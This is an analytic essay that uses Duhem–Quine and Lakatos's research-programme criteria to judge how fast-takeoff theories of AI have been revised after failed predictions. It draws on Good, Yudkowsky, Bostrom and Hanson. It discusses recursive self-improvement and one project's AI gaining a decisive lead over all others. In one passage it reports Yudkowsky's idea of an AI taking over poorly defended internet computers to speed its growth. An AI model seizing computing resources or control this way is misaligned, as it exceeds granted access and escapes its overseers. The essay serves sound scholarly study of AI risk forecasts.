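# Judging revisions to fast-takeoff theories of AI by Lakatos's criteria

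## Background: fast takeoff, and why a failed prediction does not refute a theory by itself

Fast takeoff is the hypothesis that once artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do the work of improving AI, their abilities will climb from roughly human level to far beyond it within days to months. Its supporters also think that whichever project is in front when this climb, or takeoff, starts may gain a decisive lead, an advantage large enough to dominate all others. The British statistician I. J. Good published an early form of the argument in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Opponents of fast takeoff hold a gradualist theory. They think AI's abilities and effects grow continuously across many developers, both before and during any takeoff.

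Some early supporters of fast takeoff expected a single project to pull far ahead of the others. By 2026 AI has become very capable, but no project has done so, and the best models of rival companies are close in capability. Gradualists count this as a failed prediction. Defenders answer that the forecast was for takeoff to start only once AI does AI research largely by itself, and that AI does not do so yet. This trigger condition may well be what the theory meant all along. But people can also defend a bad theory this way indefinitely, and from the outside the two cases look much the same.

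Philosophers of science have worked on this kind of problem for more than a century, mostly with examples from physics. The Duhem–Quine thesis explains why a failed prediction does not refute a theory by itself. Imre Lakatos's account of research programmes offers a way to judge how people revise the theory afterwards.

### The argument in outline

Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. With the steps that later writers added, the argument runs as follows.

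1. At some point people build an AI system that is at least as good as the best human researchers at designing AI.
2. That system designs a better one, which is a better designer in turn. This is recursive self-improvement.
3. Each gain speeds the next, so the passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it takes days to months.
4. Rivals who were a little way behind have not caught up by the time the leader's takeoff is over.
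5. The leading project, or its AI, is now so much more capable than anyone else that it holds a decisive lead.

The speed comes from step 3, which does not follow from step 2. Suppose the first redesign takes a month and every redesign brings a gain of the same size. If each one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns takes at most two months, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2. If good ideas get harder to find and each redesign takes ten per cent longer than the last, AI keeps improving itself indefinitely, but progress slows down. Step 4 depends on how the leader's head start compares with the length of the takeoff. A three-month head start is plenty if the takeoff lasts two months. If it lasts ten years, the rivals begin their own takeoffs long before the leader has finished.

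The five steps do not specify a date or describe the years before step 1. A prediction about 2026 therefore needs further assumptions, for instance about how much AI research AI systems can do by then, or how easily one company can copy another's methods.

### What a failed prediction shows

Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, sets out the logic by comparing two kinds of hypothesis. Kepler's first law is that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. If astronomers record many positions of a planet and no such ellipse fits them, the law is false. Write *h* for the hypothesis and *O* for the observation it implies:

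If *h*, then *O*. But not *O*. Therefore not *h*.

Newton's theory does not work like this. Call his three laws of motion and his law of gravity *T*. From *T* alone nothing follows about where a planet will be tonight. To get a prediction, an astronomer must add auxiliary hypotheses, *A*: how many planets there are, how heavy they are, that no force except gravity acts on them. The argument then becomes:

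If *T* and *A*, then *O*. But not *O*. Therefore not (*T* and *A*).

At least one member of the set is false, and that is all anyone can deduce.

The dispute over fast takeoff has the same form. Let *T* be the claim that AI able to do AI research sets off a fast takeoff and puts the leader far ahead. Let *A* include the assumption that the AI of 2026 can do such research largely by itself. If both are true, we would expect a runaway leader by now, and there is none. A gradualist infers that *T* is false and a defender of *T* infers that *A* is false, and neither is making a logical mistake.

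The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this general point about physics in the early twentieth century. One of his examples was an experiment by Léon Foucault. The theory that light is a stream of particles predicted that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory predicted that it travels more slowly. Foucault found that it travels more slowly, and some of his contemporaries thought this finished the particle theory for good. Duhem argued that the result counted against Newton's optics as a whole, and that physicists who cared enough could have kept the particles and changed some assumption about how water acts on them. When a prediction based on several assumptions fails, he wrote, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed".

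In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine made a much wider claim. He described all of a person's beliefs as one web that touches experience only at its edges, and wrote that "any statement can be held true come what may" if one makes drastic enough changes elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains this with Quine's example of brick houses on Elm Street. Someone who believes in the houses and then fails to see them can drop the belief, or can decide that they are on a different street, that they were wrong about what brick looks like, or that they are hallucinating. Quine thought that even the laws of logic were open to revision. He considered some of these repairs more sensible than others. He said that people prefer small changes and simple results, but he treated that preference as a matter of psychology and convenience.

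Gillies thinks that writers who speak of a single "Duhem–Quine thesis" run together two different claims. Both say that hypotheses can be tested only in groups, but Duhem exempted physiology and parts of chemistry and had a limited group in mind, while Quine exempted nothing and took the group to be the whole of science. Gillies objects to Quine that the astronomers who calculated the orbit of Uranus relied on many assumptions, but not on the fact that bees make honey from nectar. As a compromise, he proposes that high-level hypotheses in any field can be tested only in groups, but that these groups are limited in practice. Judging fast takeoff requires something like this compromise, because fast takeoff is not a theory in physics, so Duhem's version does not cover it, and the assumptions behind a forecast about AI companies are few enough to write down and examine.

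Lakatos also distinguished a weak reading of the thesis, which he accepted, from a strong one, which he rejected. On the weak reading, which is hard to deny, an experiment cannot refute one chosen hypothesis separately from the rest. On the strong reading, there is also no rational way to choose among the possible repairs. If that were so, nobody could ever show that a defence of fast takeoff, or of anything else, was a bad one.

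### Neptune and Vulcan

Two episodes from astronomy show that the choice of repair matters a great deal and can be hard to make. William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, and by the early nineteenth century astronomers knew that it was straying from its calculated path. An orbit that fitted the observations since 1781 did not fit older ones made by people who had mistaken the planet for a star. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) reviews the proposed explanations, each of which located the error in a different assumption. Alexis Bouvard, who had drawn up the tables of the planet's motion, blamed the old observations. Others suggested that a comet had hit Uranus, that it was moving through a resisting medium, or that it had a massive moon. It was also possible that gravity worked differently so far from the Sun, which would have meant that Newton's theory was wrong, or that there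 was another planet.

Evidence ruled out most of these explanations. New observations soon departed from Bouvard's tables too, so errors in the old ones could not be the only cause. A single collision could not explain a deviation that kept changing, and neither the medium nor the moon fitted a century of data. That left gravity and the unseen planet. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier never doubted Newtonian gravity, so he used the deviations to calculate where the planet would have to be. On 18 September 1846 he wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory that there was "only one single position in the ecliptic", the Sun's yearly path across the sky, where the planet could lie (translation in *That Star Is Not on the Map*, 2021). The letter arrived on 23 September. That night Galle and a younger assistant, Heinrich d'Arrest, compared the sky with a new star chart and found an uncharted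 star, which had moved by the next night. *The History of Astrometry* (2012) records that Neptune lay within one degree of the predicted place.

Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune succeeded even though one of his auxiliary hypotheses was badly wrong. To make the problem solvable, he began by assuming that the new planet was 38 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. He took this distance from the Titius–Bode rule, a rule of thumb about the spacing of planets. Neptune is about 30 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. A successful test supports the set of assumptions as a group, just as a failed one counts against the group.

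Mercury posed the same kind of problem on a much smaller scale. Its perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, shifts by about 5,600 arcseconds a century as seen from Earth (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024) attributes about 5,026 arcseconds of this to the slow wobble of the Earth's axis and about 532 to the pull of the other planets. Newtonian theory had no explanation for the remaining 42.56 ± 0.94 arcseconds.

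In 1859 Le Verrier tried what had worked before and proposed another unseen planet, this time between Mercury and the Sun, which he called Vulcan. Many people reported seeing it, and Le Verrier still believed in it when he died in 1877. Astronomers looked for it during solar eclipses, when the sky near the Sun goes dark, and the search was part of the reason for expeditions in 1901, 1905 and 1908. *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014) reports that no credible evidence ever appeared.

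An astronomer named Hall changed the law of gravity instead. In Newton's law, the force falls off with the square of the distance. Hall showed that changing the exponent from 2 to 2.00000016 would produce Mercury's missing 43 arcseconds, but the new exponent gave wrong results for the other planets. Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity solved the problem in 1915. It replaced Newton's theory of gravity altogether and gives an extra advance of 43 arcseconds a century for Mercury.

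The Vulcan hypothesis has still not been entirely abandoned. Pogossian (2025), in *And if Vulcan was a primordial black hole of planetary-mass ?*, suggests that Vulcan might be a small black hole left over from the early universe. Pogossian had earlier argued, from the failed searches, that Vulcan could not explain Mercury's motion. But a black hole with the mass of a planet would be centimetres across or smaller and would give off no light, so those searches would no longer count against it. This illustrates Quine's point, though most people would understandably find it less impressive than the prediction of Neptune.

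Astronomers explained Uranus's orbit by changing an auxiliary hypothesis, but to explain Mercury's they had to change the main theory. In 1859 the two cases looked alike, because the same astronomer was defending the same theory with the same kind of repair that had worked thirteen years earlier. Duhem advised scientists to use their good sense in such situations. He praised the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot, who had patched up the particle theory of light for years but gave it up after Foucault's experiment, although logic did not force him to. Gillies agrees with Duhem but calls his advice a starting point more than a solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on underdetermination is harsher and takes Neptune and Vulcan as evidence that good sense gives little help. That seems right here, since good sense in 1859 would surely have favoured Vulcan, and Duhem's own good sense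 did not keep him from rejecting relativity.

### Lakatos's answer to Popper

*String Theory and General Methodology* (Johansson and Matsubara, 2009) summarizes the philosopher Karl Popper's position in three norms. A theory that nobody could falsify is not scientific. A scientist should reject a falsified hypothesis and invent a new one. Scientists must not add ad hoc assumptions, which serve only to protect a theory from falsification. Critics of string theory, a proposed unified theory of physics, still argue this way when they complain that decades of work have produced no new testable prediction.

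If astronomers had followed the second norm strictly, they would have dropped Newton's theory over Mercury's orbit half a century before anyone had a better one. They would have dropped Copernicus's theory too. If the Earth goes round the Sun, nearer stars should shift slightly against farther ones over the year, and nobody detected this shift until 1838, almost three centuries after Copernicus published.

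Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher who worked in Popper's department at the London School of Economics, thought the astronomers had behaved rationally and that the rule was at fault. He illustrated this with an invented story. A small planet strays from its Newtonian path, and a physicist proposes that an unseen planet is pulling on it. Observers can't find the second planet with a bigger telescope, so the physicist proposes that a cloud of dust hides it. A satellite detects no dust, so the physicist proposes that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Nobody ever has to blame Newton's theory. Yet Lakatos stressed that each proposal was a real one, because it gave observers something new to look for, and that any of them might have turned into a triumph.

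Lakatos thought Popper too often asked whether a single theory was scientific. He therefore proposed judging a series of theories, where each comes from the one before by a change in its supporting assumptions. He called such a series a research programme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) says that a programme has a hard core and a protective belt. The hard core consists of the central claims that all the theories in the series share and that supporters decline to give up. For the Newtonians, these were the laws of motion and of gravity. The protective belt consists of the auxiliary hypotheses that people need to draw predictions from the core and that they change when a prediction fails.

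Two sets of working rules go with the core and belt. The negative heuristic is the rule that when a prediction fails, researchers should look for the fault in the belt, not the core. The positive heuristic is a rough plan for changing the belt. For example, if a planet strays from its predicted orbit, Newtonians look for another body that might be pulling on it. Lakatos stressed that researchers can follow such a plan well before any prediction fails. Newton began with a single point-like planet going round a fixed Sun, which he knew to be false by his own third law. He then let both bodies move, added more planets, and gave them size. He made these changes because he could see in advance that the simple model was inadequate, not because an observation had contradicted it.

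None of this yet separates good science from stubbornness. For that, Lakatos set two conditions:

- A programme makes theoretical progress if each new theory in the series has more empirical content than the one before, which means that it predicts some novel fact.
- It makes empirical progress if some of those novel predictions turn out to be true.

A programme is progressive if it meets both conditions and degenerating if it does not. A prediction counts as novel only if it does not follow from the earlier theories in the series, from a rival programme or from common opinion. Every revision has to add content, but confirmations need only come now and then, so supporters have some room to continue through a period without them. Lakatos's favourite successes include Halley using Newton's mechanics to predict the return of a comet, and Einstein predicting that stars near the Sun's edge would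 appear out of place during an eclipse.

Lakatos's chief example of degeneration was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the working class would grow poorer and that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrial society. When these things did not happen, they found explanations, such as attributing rising wages to imperialism. Lakatos thought the early predictions were bold, but he objected that every later addition came after the event and led to no successful prediction of its own.

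On these definitions, the proposals of Neptune and Vulcan were both theoretical progress. Each followed from the Newtonians' positive heuristic and predicted a body that nobody had any other reason to expect. Only Neptune was also empirical progress, because observers found it. Le Verrier did nothing improper in proposing Vulcan, and its failure alone did not make Newton's programme a degenerating one. The black-hole Vulcan would likewise count as theoretical progress only if it led to some observation that astronomers would not otherwise expect.

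Lakatos's standard is more lenient than Popper's, but also less definite, since programmes can meet it to different degrees. A programme can also degenerate for years and then recover, so any verdict is provisional. It is unclear whether Lakatos thought people should leave a degenerating programme without a better one to move to. Some readers take him to have said they should not, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Lakatos doubts this, because he seemed quite content for people to give up Marxism without a replacement. The question is less pressing for fast takeoff, since gradualists offer a rival.

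A more serious worry is that Lakatos took his examples from sciences with plenty of measurements, whereas no one has yet observed a takeoff of any kind. Kitajima (2025), in *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science*, applies Lakatos's criteria to an unfinished theory in quantum physics and argues that they suit incomplete theories. Kitajima points out that Lakatos himself used them on William Prout's nineteenth-century theory of atomic weights, which faced numerous anomalies. The comparison is limited because chemists could weigh Prout's elements from the start. But the criteria apply to revisions, which supporters of fast takeoff have already made, so they can be used before any takeoff happens. The trigger condition, for example, is a revision that removes a failed prediction about the present. To count as theoretical progress, it must also lead to a new prediction that gradualists would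 not make.

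## Reconstructing the theory: which claims are central and which are supporting

Applying Lakatos's criteria to fast takeoff requires first deciding what its hard core is. This was easy for Newton's programme, because its core was four published laws. Supporters of fast takeoff never agreed on such a list, and early writers did not separate their central claims from their supporting ones, so any division is a reconstruction. People who make the division after seeing the results can reach almost any verdict they like, because a defender can classify the failed claims as supporting and a critic can classify them as central. The remedy is to base the division on what particular people wrote and when they wrote it.

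### What the early authors wrote

Good had the basic idea by 1962. Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the potential of a "baby Newton", educating it, teaching it how it was made, and asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. He thought "an explosive development in science" would follow. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) raised the starting point for takeoff to an "ultraintelligent" machine, defined as one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion". He guessed that the first one would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones. He also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth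 century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*. In his argument, he did not say how long the explosion would take or claim that one project would beat the others.

Those claims came later. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in a long series of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Yudkowsky predicted "a fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". A local takeoff happens in a single AI or project rather than across the whole economy. He summed up the prediction as "AI go FOOM", meaning that the AI would become far smarter than anything else around and would soon produce technology that would take people decades to develop.

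Yudkowsky compared a new AI to a baby. Left to improve itself, it would stall almost at once, so its programmers would have to push it along. He expected the real takeoff "when the AI becomes smart enough to do AI theory", meaning that it could rewrite the field's standard textbook as well as its own code. In the same sentence, he added that the AI might reach this point in a cascade that had started at a more primitive level. His 2008 account therefore already included the trigger condition, but with a qualification that allowed takeoff to begin sooner.

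Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump because an AI could use what it learns to rewrite the algorithms it thinks with. Evolution built human brains, and brains produce science, but scientists cannot use what they learn to rewire their own neurons. He compared this feedback loop to reinvesting the interest on a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total received grows in a straight line. If the owner buys more bonds with it, growth compounds. In symbols, *y* = *mt* becomes d*y*/d*t* = *my*, whose solution is the exponential curve *y* = e^(*mt*).

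Yudkowsky did not think a real AI would follow this equation, or any other that people could solve, but he thought only two outcomes were likely. One is that improvements stop leading to further improvements. This happened to EURISKO, a program from the 1980s that improved some of its own rules, used the better rules to make a few more changes, and then stalled. The other is that each improvement leads to several more and the AI takes off. A steady, moderate climb would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, and he called this possibility the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

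In *Hard Takeoff*, one of the 2008 posts, he also wrote that discrete jumps and bottlenecks made it impossible to predict the course of a takeoff quantitatively. A commenter asked how he could then call a gradual takeoff unlikely. This is a good objection, because the likelihood of a gradual takeoff depends on returns that nobody had measured. Yudkowsky's best evidence came from evolution. The human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size, and evolution did not need longer and longer periods to make each advance towards it. That is some reason to doubt that returns diminish sharply below human level, but it is weaker evidence about what happens above it.

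In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom placed the turning point at the "crossover", after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. Thorstad (2024), in the critical study *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports that Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it lasted months or years. Bostrom thought it highly likely that takeoff would be fast or moderate. In one of his models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18. He also thought that a faster takeoff made a single winner more likely.

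These authors disagree about how long takeoff lasts. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, an entry on the forum where many supporters write, gives a third range, "minutes, days, or months". If AI went from human level to far beyond it in a year, Yudkowsky's 2008 prediction would be wrong and Bostrom's would be right, although Bostrom would call the takeoff moderate.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Five years after the debate, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to turn the argument into a research problem. He proposed that the central quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment. An AI, or a group of them, uses the results of its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which let it do more thinking. The return is how much extra thinking each round yields.

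He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. Let *k* be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes.

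It grew that slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of atoms that the fission had produced. Without those, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If all the neutrons had come at once and *k* had still been 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. So *k* determines whether growth sustains itself, but the speed also depends on the delay in each round. The delay is long for an AI that has to wait for someone to build a chip factory, and short for one that can rewrite its own software or rent more computers.

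Yudkowsky described three possibilities:

- In an intelligence fizzle, *k* is below 1. For example, performance might rise only with the logarithm of the work invested. With base-10 logarithms, 1,000 units of work yield a gain of 3. Reinvesting that gain makes 1,003 units, which yield about 3.0013, and further rounds add almost nothing.
- In an intelligence combustion, *k* is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy. AIs do a growing share of the world's research, but no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the total. Growth speeds up gradually.
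- In an intelligence explosion, *k* is well above 1 and the delays are short. The first AI to reach this point improves itself enormously before anyone has to build new hardware.

He attributed the combustion view roughly to Hanson and said the reactor was an illustration, not an argument. He also warned that any scenario this concrete brings in "large numbers of auxiliary assumptions".

It makes sense to treat returns on cognitive reinvestment as the programme's positive heuristic, its plan for developing the theory. It gives researchers work to do before any prediction fails. They can estimate the returns to larger brains, faster thinking, or more researchers, using evidence from human evolution, chess programs and the history of computing. It also helps them decide where to look when a prediction fails. If AI starts doing much of a company's research and progress hardly speeds up, a supporter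 can ask whether slow experiments or scarce chips are the cause, and other people can check the answer.

But gradualists can use the same quantity. The claim specific to fast takeoff is that *k* is well above 1 and the delays are short. Supporters could also lower their estimate of *k* after every failed prediction. To guard against this, Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its assumed returns as formal curves and state which curves past observations already rule out.

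The 2013 paper also made it easier to separate two claims that Yudkowsky had joined in the phrase "fast, local". There he asked whether one self-improving AI could pass the critical point, and whether "a global population of AIs" could do so together. In the second case, there might be an explosion without a single winner.

### Three candidate hard cores

The early texts suggest at least three places to draw the line between core and belt:

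- Narrow core: AI research done by AI can speed itself up.
- Middle core: it can, and the speed-up is abrupt enough to produce a takeoff lasting only days to months.
- Wide core: the speed-up is abrupt, and it also gives one project a decisive lead.

Good's argument clearly contains the narrow core. His word "explosion" suggests the middle one, though he gave no time span. Yudkowsky's "fast, local increase" is the wide core. Bostrom argued for an abrupt takeoff and treated the decisive lead as a likely result of it. Thorstad summarizes the hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. That is close to the middle core, since it leaves out competition between projects.

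The choice affects what the belt has to contain. Even the narrow core leads to no prediction unless one adds some auxiliary hypotheses:

- More and better thinking speeds up AI research. This would be false if researchers spent most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.
- AI gets better at finding ideas faster than the ideas get harder to find. Thorstad doubts this. Computer chips kept improving at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity in the field fell eighteen-fold, and companies kept up the pace only by spending vastly more on labour and capital.

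To predict an abrupt takeoff, one also has to assume most of the following:

- Insight matters more than hardware. In 2008 Yudkowsky suspected that a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps one from 1996, could run a mind roughly as capable as a person's. He called this a very rough guess. If it was right, an AI could improve a great deal without new chips.
- There is plenty of spare computing power. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI which was improving slowly might take over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rent more, and then speed up.
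- A good design matters more than a large store of knowledge. Douglas Lenat, who created EURISKO, came to the opposite view. He decided that AIs learn slowly because they know so little, and started a project called Cyc to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Hanson found this plausible, and pointed out that it would make a sudden takeoff from a new design less likely.
- There is little warning. If an AI below the threshold stalls whenever it tries to improve itself, the years before takeoff may look fairly ordinary. Without this assumption, the middle core implies little about those years.

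The decisive lead requires still more. Here the 2008 debate is especially useful, because Hanson drew up a list of about fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky replied that he agreed with all of them and added some of his own. Neither of them could later complain that the other had invented the list. Turned into assumptions that favour a single winner, the main ones are:

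- Secrecy: rivals learn little about what the leader is doing.
- Slow copying: even when information leaks, rivals cannot use it quickly. Hanson thought shared standards make copying easier. Yudkowsky added that competitors vary more when they build their systems in very different ways.
- A few crucial choices: success depends on one or two big ideas, which one team can have, and not on thousands of small ones.
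- Independence: the leader does not need parts or services from companies that also supply its rivals, and does not share its gains with them.
- Cumulative advantage: being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead, and this happens quickly enough for the leader to finish takeoff before rivals begin theirs.

Hanson doubted several of these. He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 how computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave a demonstration that included the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding a few years later and never dominated any industry. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend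 on thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, because better software did not give his team better brains. The example is therefore evidence against a decisive lead from good tools, but Yudkowsky could accept it and still expect a decisive lead from an AI that redesigns itself.

The table gives four hypothetical outcomes. In each, AI has already taken over AI research, so nobody can defend the theory by saying that its trigger condition has not been met.

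| What happens next | Narrow core | Middle core | Wide core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research does not speed up | False | False | False |
| Research keeps speeding up, but AI takes ten years to get far beyond human ability | True | False | False |
| Several companies' AIs get far beyond human ability in the same two months | True | True | False |
| One company's AI does so in two months, and the company then dominates the rest | True | True | True |

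In the two middle rows, people could agree about every fact and still disagree about whether the theory had failed. They could disagree in the same way about the close race between companies in 2026. At most, the race counts against the wide core and its auxiliary hypotheses, so a defender who adopts the narrow core can dismiss it as irrelevant.

Many gradualists also accept the narrow core. In the combustion scenario, too, AI contributes to AI research and growth speeds up. Lakatos does not count a prediction as novel if it also follows from a rival programme, so fast takeoff gets no credit from the narrow core that gradualism does not also get. A supporter who retreats to the narrow core after a failure keeps a claim that may well be true, but concedes most of the argument to the gradualists.

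The middle core is the better choice for the programme as a whole. Yudkowsky and Bostrom share it, it fits Good's language, and most opponents reject it. Yudkowsky observed that most critics objected to the "fast" part of his claim. Hanson, however, objected mainly to "local", and had predicted that an economy with AI workers might double in anywhere from a month to a year. At one doubling a month, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten months. An observer would have trouble telling Hanson's prediction from Yudkowsky's by speed alone, and would have to look at how suddenly the growth began and whether one project pulled far ahead of the others. The claim that one project gains a decisive lead should therefore be judged separately, and only for authors who predicted it.

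### Balance-of-power theory and its critics

Political scientists had a very similar argument in 1997 about a realist theory of how countries choose their allies. Realism explains international politics mainly by the struggle for power between states. In 1979 the realist Kenneth Waltz argued that wherever states want to survive and no government stands above them, they tend to balance, meaning they arm themselves or form alliances against the strongest power.

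Other scholars looked for the pattern and found something different. Stephen Walt studied alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and concluded that states balance against the states that threaten them, which may not be the strongest. Randall Schweller argued that states more often join the stronger side, hoping to share the rewards. The historian Paul Schroeder examined Europe from 1648 to 1945 and found that many states hid from threats or sided with the stronger power.

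In *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, Vasquez (1997) used Lakatos's criteria to argue that this line of research was degenerating. Walt had called his finding a refinement of balance-of-power theory. Schweller had presented his as truer to classical realism than Waltz's. Vasquez complained that some version of realism could now claim success whether states balanced against power, balanced against threats or did not balance at all. He compared this to the bet "Heads, I win; tails, you lose." He also objected that realists would not say which version was true, so nobody knew what evidence would make them give up realism.

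The realists' main reply was that Vasquez had lumped different theories together. Waltz (1997), in *Evaluating Theories*, objected that he had put all realists in one paradigm even though traditional and structural realists start from different assumptions. Elman and Elman (1997), in *Lakatos and Neorealism*, wrote that he had confused the whole neorealist programme, the newer branch associated with Waltz, with the single proposition that balancing is common. Walt (1997), in *The Progressive Power of Realism*, added that disagreements among realists are not evidence of degeneration. He also said that historians and philosophers of science had largely rejected Lakatos's model. Waltz said that the main test of a theory is how well it explains rather than how well it predicts.

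The realists have a point about Schweller. He attacked Waltz's account and began from a different assumption, that states seek power and expansion and not just security. When two people make opposite predictions, one of them will often be right, and neither has cheated. But Vasquez did not invent the link between Walt and Waltz, since Walt called his own theory a refinement of Waltz's. Vasquez's charge is strongest against Elman and Elman. In 1995 they answered Schroeder by saying that his evidence might hurt Waltz's theory but not the broader neorealist approach, which was compatible with states balancing, hiding or joining the stronger side. If all of these count in neorealism's favour, observing any one of them does little to support it.

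Supporters of fast takeoff could make the same mistake without anyone intending to. Suppose one author expects takeoff to come from a clever idea on modest hardware, and another expects it to come from enormous data centres. Each has made a risky prediction, but if a third person counts either result as a success for "fast takeoff", the combined prediction is no longer risky. Critics can cheat in the opposite way, by taking the boldest claim from each author and blaming the whole group when any of them fails.

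### Fixing the core in advance

The first safeguard is to take the core from texts published before the results were known, because even a careful later summary can change the claim. Thorstad's version, for example, requires machines to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which is more exact than what Good required. Authors may change their minds, but the new version should be dated as a revision, and the earlier prediction still counts. This rule also protects defenders. In 2008 Yudkowsky tied takeoff to doing AI theory, so a critic cannot say that defenders invented this condition in the 2020s to explain why takeoff had not happened.

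A verdict should also name the author whose theory it concerns. If several companies take off together within a few weeks, that refutes the "local" part of Yudkowsky's 2008 theory but not Good's argument. The record of each theory should include the author's hedges, such as Yudkowsky's remark that a cascade might start before AI could do AI theory.

Finally, neither side should be able to move a claim between core and belt once it has failed. Authors sometimes leave a claim's place unclear, as Bostrom did by presenting the decisive lead as likely but not certain. It is then better to work out and report the verdict both ways than to let the person with the most at stake decide. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century is easier to place. It was wrong, but his argument for an explosion does not depend on the date, and a reader could have seen that in 1965.

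## Comparing early predictions with what happened

Most of the failed predictions that critics cite against fast takeoff come from Yudkowsky, who made them over more than a decade. In 2008 he drew a diagram of intelligence that people still argue about. In 2011 he debated Hanson at the trading firm Jane Street, and their 2013 volume includes the transcript. In 2021 he argued with Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects a gradual takeoff, and *The fast takeoff motte bailey* quotes part of that exchange.

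Any revision of the theory has to deal with the five results in the table. The last column matters because a prediction about the years before takeoff can already have failed, but nobody can yet check a prediction about takeoff itself if the trigger condition is part of the theory.

| Prediction | Source and date | Stated or implied | Outcome by late 2026 | Before or after takeoff begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
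| Advanced AI will come from a small group and not a large industry | Yudkowsky, 2011 (debate volume, p. 436) | Stated, as the scenario he tended to imagine | Wrong so far | Before |
| Insight will matter more than computing power | Yudkowsky, 2008 and 2011 | Stated, as rough guesses | Largely wrong: AI needed both | Before |
| There will be little investment or economic effect beforehand | Yudkowsky, 2011 and 2021 | Implied for investment, stated for world GDP | Wrong about investment, not clearly wrong about GDP | Before |
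| The step from "village idiot" to "Einstein" will be short | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Implied by the diagram; he confirmed it in 2025 | Wrong: it has taken years | Before, as it turned out |
| One project will be far ahead | Yudkowsky, 2008 and 2011 | Stated for takeoff, only implied for the years before | No project is far ahead | Mainly after |

None of the five follows from Good's 1965 argument, so they belong to the record of Yudkowsky's theory and not to Good's.

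### A small team with a few insights

In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe the scenario he and his colleagues tended to imagine. A small team, much like those then trying to build general AI, finds some "new deep insights", combines them with published research, and works in its basement until it has an AI that can reprogram itself. An intelligence explosion follows. Yudkowsky defended this scenario against Hanson, though he did not claim it was the only way AI could arrive.

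Hanson compared the basement team to Captain Nemo, the fictional inventor who develops submarines and much else with a few companions and no help from the rest of the world. He argued that real inventors depend on a large economy and cannot stop others from copying them. Edinburgh gained something from its early start in the Industrial Revolution, but it needed the rest of northern Europe and never took over the world. Hanson gave the basement scenario a small chance and was glad somebody was working on it.

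The basement scenario, in which a small team makes the decisive discovery, was wrong about how AI would reach its present abilities. The leading models of 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all large companies. Christiano has argued that this changes the question from whether nine people could take over the world with AI to whether a $10 trillion company could suddenly grow to $300 trillion. He also doubted that Yudkowsky had made many predictions precise enough to score, which is fair, and a small team could in principle still make the decisive discovery.

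Yudkowsky found the scenario plausible because he suspected that a desktop computer was already powerful enough and that AI mainly lacked ideas. In 2011, after looking at what cognitive science already understood, he guessed that AI needed about ten more insights as deep as Judea Pearl's work on causality. He was sure that it needed more than one and thought it probably needed fewer than a hundred.

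Yudkowsky drew part of his evidence from biology. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, and he took at least 90 per cent of it to be junk. The rest has to specify the whole body, so he concluded that the brain's design must be fairly simple, simpler than Microsoft's Windows Vista. He also pointed out that chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as people and split from our line only about five million years ago, yet contribute nothing to science. A small change in design had apparently made an enormous difference. When Hanson objected that an AI in a basement would need many such improvements to beat the rest of the world, Yudkowsky replied that it might need only "one or two".

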